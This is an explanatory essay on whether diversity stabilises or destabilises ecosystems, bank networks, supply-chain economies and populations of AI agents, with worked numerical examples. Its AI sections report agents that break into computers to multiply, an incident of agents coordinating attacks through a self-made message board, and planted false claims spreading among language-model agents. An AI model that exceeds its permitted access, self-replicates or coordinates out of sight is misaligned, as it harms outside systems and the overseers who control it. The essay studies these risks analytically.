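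In 2018 Frank Pennekamp and colleagues found a clearer conflict between two kinds of stability. They kept communities of up to six species of ciliates, single-celled organisms that live in water, at a range of temperatures. Communities with more species had steadier total biomass over time, but warming reduced their biomass more. This is possible because a community may hold steady at any one temperature, but at a much lower biomass when it is warm. So adding species would help against ordinary fluctuations in this system, but might not be desirable if the concern is a warmer climate.

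Kunze, Striebel and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the net effect of biodiversity on ecological stability*, suggest a reason for results like this. A species-rich community may have more growth to lose if its fastest-growing species are also the least tolerant of disturbance. They conclude from recent models and syntheses that there is no universal relation between diversity and stability, because the effect of diversity depends on the kind of stability and on the disturbance.

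Their own experiment used five species of diatoms, a kind of alga, from the North Sea. They grew each species alone and in mixtures of two, four or five, then warmed the water gradually, made its temperature fluctuate daily, or did both. For each mixture they calculated an expected response from how the species had coped alone and how much each contributed to an undisturbed mixture. Overall, the mixtures were more stable than expected. This advantage was largest with two species, and under gradual warming the mixtures with more species were less stable than expected.

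This doesn't mean that two species are the most stable number. The expected response is an average across species, so it already includes the basic portfolio effect, and the experiment measured only what mixing adds beyond that. Also, only one mixture can contain all five species, so its result could reflect those particular diatoms as much as their number.

Evidence from whole food webs is more mixed than evidence from plants alone. *Relationships of temperature and biodiversity with stability of natural aquatic food webs* compared 19 natural plankton food webs. In webs with more species, abundances varied less over time, but these webs scored lower on another stability measure, based on how quickly a range of nearby states contracts. Warmer water was associated with lower stability on both measures. Because the study compared existing webs, other differences between them could explain some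 of these patterns.

### Steady totals and unsteady species

At Cedar Creek, plots planted with more species were steadier, but the average species in them was less steady. Lehman and Tilman's models of competing plants, published in 2000, produce the same pattern.

In one of these models, which Tilman had described the year before, plants compete for a single resource while the temperature fluctuates at random. Each species competes best at a particular temperature. At that temperature, it expands and takes resources from the others, but the temperature changes before it can exclude them. As the number of species rose from 1 to 12, the variance of the total biomass fell more than twentyfold, while individual species became about a third less steady. The other models, built on different assumptions, gave similar results.

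The power law accounts for both the steadier communities and the less steady populations within them whenever z is between 1 and 2. Tilman considered the population result consistent with May's, but it doesn't confirm May's result. May's instability comes from interactions between species, whereas under the power law populations become less steady as they become rarer, even if the species have no effect on one another's fluctuations.

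In an addition to the 1974 printing of his book on the stability of model ecosystems, May suggested that diversity might make the properties of a whole ecosystem steadier while making its populations less steady. According to Tilman, Isbell and Cowles, ecologists generally overlooked this suggestion for the next twenty years.

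## Did the result carry over to banks and whole economies?

The result carried over only in part. The best evidence is that when banks spread their business over more places, each becomes safer but their fortunes become more closely tied. This effect doesn't depend on May's theorem. In models closer to the theorem, adding banks, loans or supply links can make a network unstable, but there is little evidence that real economies behave this way.

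### Banks in place of species

May himself helped start applying these ideas from ecology to banking. *Ecology for bankers*, which he wrote with Levin and Sugihara in 2008, compared ecosystems with Fedwire, the system American banks use to send each other money. Banks take the place of species, a transfer between two banks is a link, and the size of the flow is the strength of the link.

Just over 5,000 banks used Fedwire on an average day. Connectance was about 0.003, so the average bank dealt with 15 others, but most banks had only a few partners while a few hubs had thousands. Sixty-six banks accounted for 75 percent of the value transferred, and large banks dealt disproportionately with small ones. Some ecosystems also have few strong links, and generalists connected mainly to specialists. May and colleagues suggested that these features might stabilise both kinds of network.

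We can't put the Fedwire figures into May's condition, because a payment doesn't measure one bank's effect on another's growth. A bank that sends a million dollars for a customer may leave the receiving bank no safer or weaker. May and colleagues accepted that payments might be the wrong network to study, since a crisis could instead spread through rumours or what banks owe each other. Expectations also matter, because a bank run, unlike a storm, becomes more likely when people expect it.

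After the financial crisis, May and Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England studied what banks owe each other in *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (2011). In their model, a link is a loan between banks, and each bank also has deposits and outside assets such as mortgages. A bank's capital is what it owns minus what it owes, and the bank fails if its losses exceed its capital. Capital is perhaps the nearest equivalent to self-regulation, because it absorbs a shock before the shock can spread.

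Suppose a bank fails and cannot repay 20 million that it borrowed in equal parts from other banks:

| Lenders | Loss for each | If each has 4 million of capital | If each has 1 million of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 million | All 4 fail | All 4 fail |
| 10 | 2 million | None fail | All 10 fail |

When banks have more lenders, one bank's failure is less likely to spread, but if it does spread, it brings down more banks. In May's model, extra links always bring a community closer to instability if their strength stays the same. In the banking case, the links get weaker as their number grows, much as a predator's effect on each prey species weakens when it divides its effort among more of them.

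Haldane and May thought falling asset prices were almost surely a bigger danger than unpaid loans. When failing banks sell assets in a hurry, every other bank holding those assets loses money, so the shock grows with each failure. Banks may also stop lending to each other, as they did in the crisis, and each bank that calls in its loans pushes others to do the same. Spreading loans among more lenders does not dilute either shock.

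### Should an analogy guide policy?

Haldane and May recommended that banks hold more capital and more assets they can sell quickly. The requirements would be strictest for banks whose failure would do the most damage to others, just as health programmes concentrate on the people who infect the most others. They also wanted regulators to encourage banks to differ from one another, to separate risky trading from ordinary banking, and to route trades in derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else) through central clearing houses.

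Little of this follows from May's theorem. The case for more capital comes from the balance sheets, and the idea of targeting the most dangerous banks comes from epidemiology. Separating risky activities has a closer parallel in ecology, the idea that modules contain damage, but modules had at best a moderate effect on local stability in the large model communities described earlier. May and colleagues also warned in 2008 that dividing up the financial system in the wrong way could stop cash from reaching the places that need it.

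*Nature* printed two responses in the same issue. In *Proposing policy by analogy is risky*, the physicist Neil Johnson compared the models to a paper plane, which is good for explaining flight but which nobody would board if it were scaled up to the size of a 747. People know enough about planes to see the difference, but they have much poorer intuition about finance. Small changes in what counts as a node or a link can turn a stable model into an unstable one, so he wanted rigorous tests against financial data before anyone proposed policies. He added that connections in a market can change in an instant, which standard food web models do not allow for.

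The lending example above supports Johnson, since going from four lenders to ten either stops the failures or more than doubles them, depending on how much capital the lenders have. He also criticized a model by Caccioli, Marsili and Vivo that Haldane and May had relied on. In that model, adding new kinds of derivatives eventually makes trading extremely sensitive to small changes in the premium banks demand for risk. Caccioli, Marsili and Vivo had themselves written that the model's relevance to real markets depended on parameter estimates that would be hard to obtain.

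Thomas Lux, an economist at Kiel, took the other side. He thought that similar patterns of connection might produce similar behaviour in very different systems, though he did not want to treat banks as predators and prey. Economists had studied mainly how a single bank or investor makes the best choice, so bank regulation had ignored the system as a whole. The failure of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in 2008, which nearly brought down the others, showed how much damage this could do.

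Johnson and Lux disagreed less than readers might expect from the two headlines. Johnson accepted that policymakers should treat markets as complex systems, and Lux agreed that researchers had to go beyond analogies and measure how banks are connected. Lux made a good case for studying financial networks, but that doesn't answer Johnson's objection to basing policy on untested models.

### Safer banks in a riskier system

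Haldane and May claimed that before the crisis, each bank tried to reduce its risk by spreading its money over many assets, but the banks did this in similar ways and so became more alike. This claim has since had something like the test Johnson asked for. In *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*, Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011) studied the conflict between diversification within each bank and diversity among banks.

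A small example shows how it arises. Each asset ends the year worth anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, independently of the other assets. A bank fails if the average value of its assets is less than 10.

| What two banks hold | Chance that a given bank fails | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| One asset each, not the same one | 10% | 1% |
| The same two assets, half of each | 2% | 2% |
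| Two assets each, with none in common | 2% | 0.04% |

If the banks in the first row both switch to the same mixture, each becomes five times safer, but they fail together twice as often. The increase in joint failures gets much larger with more banks. For N banks and N assets, the chance that all the banks fail together becomes N^N/N! times as high, which is 26 times for five banks and about 2,800 times for ten.

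Which arrangement is better depends on how much worse a double failure is than a single one. If a single failure costs 1 and a double failure costs K, the expected cost is 0.18 + 0.01K in the first row and 0.02K in the second, so the identical banks are better unless K is more than 18. The last row is better than both, so diversification and diversity don't have to conflict if there are enough unrelated assets for both banks. In a crisis there may not be enough, because many assets lose value at once.

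American states used to restrict banks from other states and lifted these restrictions at different times, which gives economists a natural experiment. *Does the Geographic Expansion of Bank Assets Reduce Risk?* (2016) found that expanding into more areas made the average American banking group substantially less risky. *Bank Geographic Diversification and Systemic Risk* (Chu, Deng and colleagues, 2020) used the lifting of the restrictions to estimate the effect on the whole system, and found that geographic diversification increased systemic risk, partly by making banks' assets more similar.

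These two results match the two halves of the argument. Chu and colleagues measured systemic risk by how much the outlook for the financial system worsens when a given bank is in distress, and by how closely banks move with the market. They did not count joint failures, which are too rare to give much data. The results also concern what banks own rather than the loans between them, so they are closer to the portfolio effect among salmon populations than to May's theorem.

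### Loans that form loops

Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues (2016) came closer to the theorem in *Pathways towards instability in financial networks*. They built a matrix in which each entry is the amount one bank has lent to another, divided by the lender's capital. The sum of a bank's row is its interbank leverage. For example, a bank with 10 million in capital that has lent 8 million to one bank and 4 million to another has entries of 0.8 and 0.4, so its interbank leverage is 1.2.

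When a borrower loses capital, it becomes more likely to default, so its lenders mark down their loans and lose capital themselves. If lenders recover nothing from a bank that defaults, the network is stable when

λ_max < 1

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix. This holds however default risk depends on losses, provided that the risk rises slowly at first and faster as a bank approaches failure. If λ_max is above 1, the network may amplify a shock, depending on how quickly default risk rises.

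May's matrix has positive and negative entries that partly cancel, but every entry in the interbank matrix is zero or positive, because a borrower's loss never benefits its lender. A hundred random effects of size 0.02 combine to about 0.2 in May's model, while a hundred loans of that size add up to 2. In a large random network, λ_max therefore approaches the average interbank leverage instead of growing like σ√(SC). The closest parallel in the earlier theory is the single outlying eigenvalue that appears when most species help each other.

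The number of banks still matters. Small networks can be stable even when the average leverage is above 1, because they may have few loops. Without any loops, λ_max is zero. Bardoscia and colleagues found that if banks join such a network while average leverage stays the same, the network eventually becomes unstable.

Suppose bank A has lent to bank B, B to bank C, and C to A, and each loan equals 80 percent of the lender's capital. Each lender marks down its loan by the same percentage as the borrower's capital has fallen. If A loses 10 percent of its capital, C loses 8 percent, B loses 6.4 percent, and A then loses another 5.1 percent, so the shock fades with each round. If A is also in a second loop of the same kind, with banks D and E, it loses 5.1 percent through each loop. The total of 10.2 percent is more than the initial 10 percent, so each round is slightly worse than the one before.

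In this example, no loan is larger than the lender's capital, and the average interbank leverage is only 0.96. A rule limiting the size of each loan would therefore not prevent the instability. The rule might add to the instability if banks respond by lending to more partners, which creates more loops.

Bank A has to lend more in total to join the second loop, but instability can also appear without any bank lending more. The researchers took the 2013 balance sheets of the 50 largest listed banks in the European Union and started with a network that had no loops. They then added loans at random, adjusting the amounts each time to keep every bank's total lending and borrowing the same. Some networks became unstable with only about 74 loans, or 3 percent of those possible. Further loans sometimes made them stable again, because a loan that creates no new loop can draw money away from the existing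 loops. With every possible loan in place, the network was unstable.

The researchers used real totals in this experiment but invented the loans between particular banks, because the actual loans are confidential. They also assumed that lenders recover nothing from a bank that defaults. If lenders recovered half, λ_max would be half as large. The experiment therefore shows that loans consistent with real balance sheets could form an unstable network, but not that European banks were unstable in 2013.

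Many earlier studies concluded that losses spreading through interbank loans would be very small. Bardoscia and colleagues blame the model behind those studies, in which a loan loses value only if the borrower defaults and lenders immediately recover whatever the borrower has left. They cite an estimate that two-thirds of the losses from borrowers' worsening credit came from markdowns and only one-third from defaults. This estimate is a good reason to include markdowns, but it doesn't show whether they are large enough to keep a shock growing. Regulators often have data on individual loans, so they could calculate λ_max for real networks.

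### Firms that depend on one another

Moran and Bouchaud (2019), in *May's Instability in Large Economies*, extended the idea from banks to whole economies. In their model, firms are the species and a link means that one firm needs another's product. In the simplest version, a firm uses J units from each of c suppliers to make z units of its own product, and it cannot replace one input with another. If all firms are alike, z − Jc units are left for households. The economy can therefore work only if

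z > Jc

With J = 1 and c = 4, a firm that makes 5 units leaves one unit for households, while a firm that makes 4 leaves none. If products become more complicated and need a fifth input, the economy with 5-unit firms also stops working unless its firms become more productive.

Moran and Bouchaud call this the equivalent of May's criterion. More precisely, it is a feasibility condition, because it determines whether an equilibrium with positive prices and outputs exists. They did not study how an economy moves after a disturbance, leaving that for later work. As with the loans, all the links have the same sign, so the limit depends on the number of suppliers rather than its square root.

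An economy close to this limit is very sensitive to small changes in z, because prices relative to wages are proportional to 1/(z − Jc). Suppose Jc is 4 and every firm's z falls by 0.05. Prices relative to wages rise by about 5 percent if z was 5 and double if z was 4.1. If z was 4.04, it falls below Jc and no set of positive prices works.

Moran and Bouchaud then simulated 1,500 firms almost exactly at the limit and made one firm slightly less productive. When the firms were similar, most of the resulting crises hit nearly the whole economy. When they differed enough in productivity, crises of all sizes occurred. This could help explain why economies fluctuate so much even when economists can find no large shock.

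But the researchers put the simulated economies at the limit themselves, and they acknowledge that the main question is why a real economy would be there. They suggest that an economy moves towards the limit as new firms appear, products become more complicated, and firms raise their profit margins or drop spare suppliers to save money. Becoming more productive is also costly, so firms may do so only as much as they must. Each of these explanations is plausible, but the model leaves out firms' ability to look for new suppliers when an old one gets into trouble. The result also requires inputs to be hard to replace. Under a common assumption in economics that makes them easier to replace, a workable equilibrium always exists.

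After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, a shortage of a few seemingly unimportant components severely disrupted car production. This is some evidence for the assumption that inputs can be hard to replace, but it doesn't support the claim that whole economies sit near the limit.

Moran and Bouchaud compared the model with a 2015 network of 10,447 companies and 40,300 supply relationships. They knew who supplied whom, but not how much or how productive the companies were, so they treated all companies and all links as equal. The eigenvalues looked broadly like those of the model. Among the few dozen companies with the most influence on the eigenvalue closest to instability, such as HP and Samsung, sales tended to rise with influence, as the theory predicts. But larger companies also have more suppliers and customers to report, so one would expect some relation like this anyway. Without data on productivity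 and supply quantities, Moran and Bouchaud could not determine how close the economy was to the limit. *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026) still describes the idea that closeness to this limit explains large business cycles as a conjecture.

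## How far do AI systems resemble species in an ecosystem?

AI systems resemble species closely enough for May's mathematics to apply in principle, because they affect one another and those effects can feed back. But researchers don't agree on what counts as a species among AI systems or how to measure one system's effect on another, so nobody can yet work out whether a real population of AI systems is within May's limit for stability. May's model also leaves out several features of AI, some of which make such a population more fragile, while others make it easier to control.

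May's argument needs quantities that affect one another, an equilibrium and small disturbances, but nothing specifically biological. May wrote in 1972 that the argument was general, and Dunne also describes May's paper as being about large systems of interacting components. The quantities don't have to be population sizes. For a group of AI trading programs, xᵢ could be how far program i's orders are above their usual level.

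There are good reasons to expect feedback among AI systems. *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) points out that AI models learn partly from text written by earlier models, and that developers increasingly use AI models to test the safety of others. Developers also build many products on the same trained model, called a base model, so a small defect in it can appear in all of them.

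### What would count as a species?

| Ecological term | Possible counterparts in AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Species | Base models, products or running copies | The choice can change S by a factor of thousands |
| Abundance | Number of copies, computing power or share of use | These can move in opposite directions |
| Interaction | Messages, training data, competition for users, or one model judging another | Some take seconds and others months |
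| Self-regulation | Budgets, limited demand or human limits | Some limits apply to all systems jointly |

Suppose ten products use the same base model, and each runs 1,000 copies of it. Counting products gives S = 10, while counting copies gives S = 10,000. If σ and C are both 0.1 and d = 1, σ√(SC) is 0.1 for products, far below May's limit of 1, and about 3.2 for copies, far above it.

In reality, the other quantities would change with the unit too. If each product is a species, the effects of its copies on one another become part of its self-regulation. A careful conversion might therefore give the same answer whether products or copies count as species, but it would require measuring how the copies affect each other.

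Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, treat each running instance as an individual. They define an instance as the amount of computing power needed to run one copy of a reference model. A larger model counts as several instances, so population size measures computing power. Instances that share a policy, such as those of one model family, form a lineage, the closest equivalent to a species in their framework.

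Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, count active AI systems instead. An AI agent is a system that pursues a task by taking actions over many steps, and some agents act as controllers that assign work to subagents. Crawley and Tanaka count a controller and its subagents as one unit if they act as one system. For a controller with 50 subagents, Lo and Zhao would count 51 instances if each needs as much computing power as the reference model. Lo and Zhao's count suits questions about resources, while Crawley and Tanaka's is closer to the number of systems that can act separately.

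A biologist might instead group models by whether they can interbreed. Developers can combine two models by averaging their weights, the learned numbers that determine what a model does. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, found that lineages lose the ability to merge when they have learned conflicting conventions, but not when they have only drifted apart. The ability to merge could mark a species boundary for questions about inheritance. It is less useful for May's question, because two models that cannot merge may still affect each other in the same way when deployed.

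### What would count as an interaction?

Competition for users is the easiest interaction to express mathematically. In *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), each customer chooses one base model based on its quality and price, and a model's market share is its attractiveness divided by the total attractiveness of all models. Suppose three models have shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent. If the first becomes 20 percent more attractive, the shares become about 55, 27 and 18 percent, and both rivals lose about 9 percent of their users. Every model affects every other, so connectance is 1, and all the effects are negative, whereas in May's model they average zero.

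Models can influence one another through training data without direct contact, though more slowly. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) compares this to niche construction, in which organisms change the environment that later generations must adapt to, as beavers do when they build dams. An old model can influence a new one this way without being influenced in return. Gardner found that one-way links cannot destabilise a self-regulating system unless they form a loop, which happens here if developers keep retraining several models on one another's output.

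When one model judges another, the influence runs one way if the judge never changes, but both ways if developers later train the judge on the other model's answers. Messages between models can go in either direction from the start, and the same link can help the receiving model when it carries a correct finding and harm it when it carries an error.

These links are much easier to draw than to quantify. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) presents a notation for modelling interacting AI systems, but describes the notation as having a syntax and no semantics yet. A diagram in this notation can show which systems affect which others, but filling in May's matrix also requires knowing how strong each effect is.

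### What keeps an AI population in check?

May assumed that each species would return to equilibrium on its own. Crawley and Tanaka's model shows how badly this assumption could fail for AI. They consider agents that break into computers and use them to start more agents. If N is the number of agents, then

τ dN/dt = N(κp(N) − μ)

Here τ is the length of one attempt to add agents, p(N) is the chance that a joint attempt succeeds, κ is the number of agents added per existing agent when an attempt succeeds, and μ is the fraction of agents lost during an attempt. Because agents share what they discover, p(N) rises with N.

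In one example, 16 agents succeed 10 percent of the time, and the population needs a 20 percent success rate to replace its losses. Each doubling of the population reduces the chance of failure by about 2.4 percent. The success rate reaches 20 percent at about 463 agents, so a smaller population shrinks and a larger one grows. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect. It is named after Warder Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

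At 463 agents the population is at equilibrium, but one extra agent makes it grow further. Self-regulation is therefore negative, and the population fails May's condition even without links to other species. Crawley and Tanaka assume that computers to break into never become scarce and that larger populations are no easier to detect. Relaxing either assumption could make self-regulation positive. Crawley and Tanaka don't claim that existing populations are near such a threshold, and the published OpenAI data they use cover groups of at most 16 agents doing cybersecurity tasks.

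A limited supply of computing power counts only partly as self-regulation. *Models of Ecological Fitting* (2026) contrasts the standard Lotka–Volterra model, in which each species has its own limit, with one in which all species share a single limit. Two equally good AI models that run on the same chips share a single limit, because an extra copy of either leaves less room for both. In the notation of the earlier two-species example, each has a self-effect of −1 and an effect of −1 on the other, which gives eigenvalues of −2 and 0. If the total number of copies rises too high, it falls back, but nothing reverses a gain by one model at the other's expense.

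A shortage of chips can thus stabilize the total population of AI systems while each model's share of it keeps changing. For the shares to stabilize too, each model needs some limit of its own, such as a budget or a group of users who prefer its rival. Simulations of agents often omit resource limits. *TerraLingua* (2026) criticizes earlier work on groups of language-model agents for this omission, and introduces an artificial world in which agents must survive and reproduce under such limits.

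### Borrowing equations, measurements and words

An equation from ecology holds for AI whenever its assumptions do. Gilestro's work on training data is a good example. A model trained on its predecessor's output tends to lose rare knowledge, much as a small population loses rare genes, and adding real data acts like immigration. If each generation receives m real examples, and these are a small share of its training data, the diversity that remains is about

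2m / (2m + 1)

of the diversity in the real data. One example preserves two-thirds of it and ten preserve 95 percent, however large the rest of the training set is. Population genetics has the same formula for migrants.

Gilestro then tested how far real networks depart from the exact model. In one setting, the model needed about 5 percent real data to preserve diversity, while an image-generating network needed about 10 percent because it favours common cases too strongly. The equation was a useful starting point, but finding the correction required an experiment. Gilestro also labels each entry in his dictionary of biological and AI terms as derived, measured or only proposed, which more people who use such analogies should do.

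*The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) proposes using ecological models to assess the risk from AI, and illustrates the method by deriving three risk indicators from population and ecosystem models. Such indicators are more testable than a general comparison between AI and ecology because they can turn out to be wrong. But using them requires first deciding what to count, and Johnson's objection to basing bank policy on untested models applies here too.

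A pattern measured in nature is riskier to apply to AI than an equation, because the pattern's cause may be missing in AI. Soil food webs seem to lack heavy loops because there is less living matter at each higher feeding level, and AI systems have no such levels. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, tested a pattern from biology on 1.86 million models from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They found that models adapted from the same parent were more like each other than like the parent. Random changes would have had the opposite effect, since each sibling changes separately. Developers who adapt the same model tend to change it in the same direction, for instance by dropping support for languages other than English.

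That result concerns the descriptions developers attach to their models, which Laufer and colleagues treat as the models' DNA. It is good evidence that the changes are not random, but it doesn't measure how similarly the models behave.

Sometimes only the vocabulary of ecology carries over to AI systems. *Model Medicine* (2026) applies terms such as competition, symbiosis and predation to AI models, and gives adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model fail, as its example of predation. In Allesina and Tang's calculations, predator–prey links are much more stable than random ones because a predator gains from what its prey loses. An adversarial attack may harm one model without benefiting another, so calling it predation gives no reason to expect the same stability. The comparison is closer if the attacker gains computing power that the victim loses.

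### Which differences matter most?

Copies of a model are identical, so their errors are not independent, but in May's terms this is dangerous mainly when the copies reinforce one another's errors. In May's calculation, the effects that members have on one another are random and partly cancel. With self-restraint d = 1, connectance of 1 and effects of typical size 0.05, a random community can have up to 400 members and stay stable. If all the members are copies that reinforce one another's errors, every effect is +0.05 and the limit falls to 21. If they counteract one another's errors, every effect is −0.05 and there is no limit, because each copy still restrains itself more than it restrains any other.

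Shared failures also matter. Lo and Zhao study lineages whose instances can fail together because they share weights and infrastructure. After a failure, people restore some instances, favouring those that have been helping them. Helping uses resources in normal times but raises an instance's chance of being restored. If failures occur in 2 percent of generations and helping uses a tenth of an instance's resources, natural selection favours helping at most 20 percent of the time. This result assumes that people always recognise which instances helped and that the lineage cannot recover by itself.

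The insurance depends on instances choosing independently. Suppose people restore every helpful instance and none of the others. If half the instances help, half the lineage survives a failure. If all of them make the same choice, and are as likely to help as not, there is a 50 percent chance that the entire lineage is lost. Lo and Zhao call independence an approximation when several instances act together as one model. The approximation may also be poor for separate copies of a model that respond to the same situation in the same way.

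One decision can also change or remove a model everywhere, whereas nobody could remove a species of tree from every forest on the same day. *The Next Ecology*, a forum post, reports that the US government suspended access to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, from 12 to 30 June 2026. Withdrawing a model disrupts everything that relies on it at once, a much larger disturbance than the small ones in May's theorem. But a developer can also change or withdraw a model to stop a fault before it spreads, unless people have already downloaded the model and run it themselves.

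New links can form within seconds. Crawley and Tanaka describe an incident in which OpenAI's agents created a message board inside the company's infrastructure and used it to coordinate attacks on outside systems. Suppose 1,000 agents each read messages from 20 others, with σ = 0.1, so that σ√(SC) in May's condition is about 0.45. If all of them start reading everyone's messages on a shared board, this value rises to about 3.2, unless each message has less influence when there are more to read. An operator who notices in time can also close the board within seconds.

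In the Lotka–Volterra model, one species affects another only through its abundance. AI agents can also affect one another through the content of their messages, so a single agent can change what all the others do. According to *Conversable Complexity* (2026), the models in groups of language agents often stay largely unchanged while their conventions, incentives and shared knowledge evolve. The entries in the community matrix may therefore change even when the models, which correspond to species, do not. This would make forecasts based on fixed entries unreliable. However, researchers can read many of the agents' messages, while ecologists usually have to infer interactions from changes in abundance.

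AI populations are also new. Bunin's calculations showed that species that survive a long process of arrivals and extinctions fit together in ways that a random set does not. AI systems have had little time for such filtering, so the persistence of old forests is weak evidence that a large AI ecosystem would persist. AI populations may not even have an equilibrium to return to, because they are still growing. Hugging Face had 1.86 million models in Laufer and colleagues' data and, according to Gilestro, passed three million by 2026, though many of these probably have little effect on one another.

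People can offset some of this because they design the rules. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) argues that evolution need not make AI selfish or dangerous, because the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. Engineers can also check a particular design instead of relying on what random systems usually do. *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?* (2026) recasts May's problem as a search for a stability certificate, a measure of total disturbance that always falls over time.

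The earlier example of a disturbance that grows before it fades has such a certificate. There, species 2 affected species 1 with a strength of 3, and x₁² + x₂² could rise at first. But if we give species 2 more weight and use V = x₁² + 3x₂², then

dV/dt = −2(x₁ − 1.5x₂)² − 1.5x₂²

This is negative for any disturbance, so V always falls and the system must return to equilibrium. For a group of AI systems, a designer could limit the links between them until a similar proof of stability exists. The proof would hold only while the systems affect each other as the designer assumed.

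But designing the rules doesn't guarantee the intended result. Lo and Zhao describe a case where people restrict the copying of AI systems they judge unhelpful, but misjudge 10 percent of them. Helpful systems do best only if the penalty removes between about 12 and 56 percent of an instance's offspring. Openly unhelpful systems do better if the penalty is weaker, and systems that only look helpful do better if it is stronger, because helpful systems then lose too many offspring when people misjudge them.

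Stability may not be what people want. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) models humans and AI as mutualists, with governance as a stabilising force. In simulations, too little or too much governance could lead to domination or lock the system into a state with weak benefits. Such a state could be stable, like a turbid lake, and still be one that people should try to leave.

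In some of Lo and Zhao's simulations, people did better when AI systems failed more often. In one of two runs with the same starting conditions, AI systems suffered five shared failures during the first human generation, which slowed their growth and gave people time to become more numerous and better able to reward helpful behaviour. In the other run, which had only one failure, AI systems grew faster, their helpful behaviour disappeared, and the human population declined towards zero. The result depends on the assumption that AI systems harm people whenever they aren't helping them, and Lo and Zhao don't present it as a forecast.

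## Does a group of AI agents become less stable as it grows?

In theory, a group can become less stable as it grows if each new agent adds to the total influence on the others. Experiments haven't yet shown this in language-model agents, mainly because they weren't testing May's claim. Most show either that bad behaviour spreads from agent to agent or that teams neglect problems a single agent would have dealt with. In the experiment with the widest range of group sizes, larger groups were usually more predictable than small ones.

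### Learners in random games

The result most similar to May's comes from game theory, where a game is any situation in which each player's payoff depends on what all the players do. In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, Galla and Farmer (2011) generated games at random, much as May had generated ecosystems. Each game had two players with 50 possible moves each. Every combination of moves gave each player a random payoff, which stayed fixed while the players learned from experience.

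Each player keeps a score Q for every move and updates it after each round:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + what the move would have earned

The player then picks each move with a probability proportional to e^(βQ). The parameter α sets how fast the player forgets, and β sets how strongly it favours moves with high scores. A payoff from ten rounds ago counts for 35 percent as much as a new one if α = 0.1, and 90 percent as much if α = 0.01.

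In games where one player's gain was the other's loss, players who forgot quickly settled into fixed strategies. When players had long memories and their payoffs were unrelated, they often never settled. Their strategies cycled or changed chaotically as each player adjusted to the other, and a move could go almost unused for a long time before suddenly becoming common. Galla and Farmer compared their settings with experiments on people and concluded that real decisions may well fall near or inside the chaotic range.

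Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the model to p players. If the payoffs are unrelated and there are very many moves, the players settle on a single stable outcome only if

√(e(p − 1)) < α/β

where e is about 2.718. This looks a lot like May's condition. Forgetting pulls each player back towards using all moves equally, much as self-regulation pulls a species back to its equilibrium. The square root appears for the same reason as May's: the other p − 1 players each disturb a player's payoffs in a random direction, so their effects partly cancel. Two players need α/β to be above 1.65, five need 3.3 and 101 need 16.5. Players who would settle in a pair may therefore never settle in a group of five, even though none of them has changed.

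Opposed interests stabilize two players much as they stabilize a closely coupled predator and prey. If one player always loses what the other wins, any amount of forgetting is enough for them to settle. This effect weakens with more players because, like the species in a large portfolio, they can't all be strongly opposed to one another. When players have interests in common, a larger group is more likely to have several stable outcomes than to become chaotic.

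The simulations covered at most five players, and in the five-player games each player had only four moves. Larger games quickly become impossible to store, since ten players with ten moves each would need 100 billion random payoffs. The five-player groups settled somewhat more easily than the formula predicts, probably because each player had so few moves.

This result extends May's claim more directly than the others in this section. It applies best to systems that keep learning from their payoffs, as some trading programs might. It applies less well to today's language-model agents, which usually work with fixed weights and influence one another through what they write.

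### How a false claim spreads

Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, models language-model agents that read one another's answers over several rounds. Let Hᵢ be the share of agent i's claims that are false. In the next round it becomes

Pᵢ₁H₁ + Pᵢ₂H₂ + … + PᵢₙHₙ + new errors

where Pᵢⱼ measures how far agent j's false claims carry over to agent i. Whether they fade or spread depends on the spectral radius of this table of influences, which is the size of its largest eigenvalue. If it is below 1, false claims fade from round to round. If it is above 1, they multiply.

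The condition is the same as the one for loans between banks, because every entry in the matrix is again zero or positive, so no effects cancel out. Suppose each agent reads all the others and adopts 15 percent of each one's false claims. The spectral radius is then 0.15 times the number of other agents, which is 0.75 for a group of six and 1.05 for a group of eight. A false claim would die out in the group of six and spread in the group of eight, unless agents pay less attention to each message when they have more to read.

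Jamshidi tested groups of six agents, built from three models, on 1,317 factual questions over five rounds. When an attacker planted false claims or corrupted the fact-checker, the share of false claims grew by 18 percent in a ring, where agents had few neighbours, and by 37 percent when every agent read all the others. It grew most, by 45 percent, in networks with a few highly connected hubs. Without an attack, the share stayed level or fell slightly.

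That fits the idea that more paths help false claims spread, but it is a weak test of the threshold. In the ring, the total influence on each agent averaged 0.86, which should have made false claims fade, but they increased. New errors in each round might explain this. The comparison also changed the network's shape rather than its size. Although false claims multiplied between rounds, they ended up as a slightly smaller share of the groups' claims (11.8 percent) than of a single agent's (13.1 percent).

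### When correction comes too late

In Jamshidi's tests, checking claims against outside evidence helped more than any other single defence. But checking takes time, and *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Itkin, 2026) shows that correction can itself cause instability if it is too strong or too late.

In the simplest case, x is an agent's error and the checker responds to the error of two rounds earlier:

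xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − βxₜ₋₂

Here β is the strength of the correction. Suppose the error has been 10 for the last three rounds when the checker starts work:

| Round | Error if β = 0.3 | Error if β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 4.0 | −6.0 |
| 4 | −1.1 | −15.6 |
| 6 | −2.6 | 0.4 |
| 8 | −1.6 | 21.5 |

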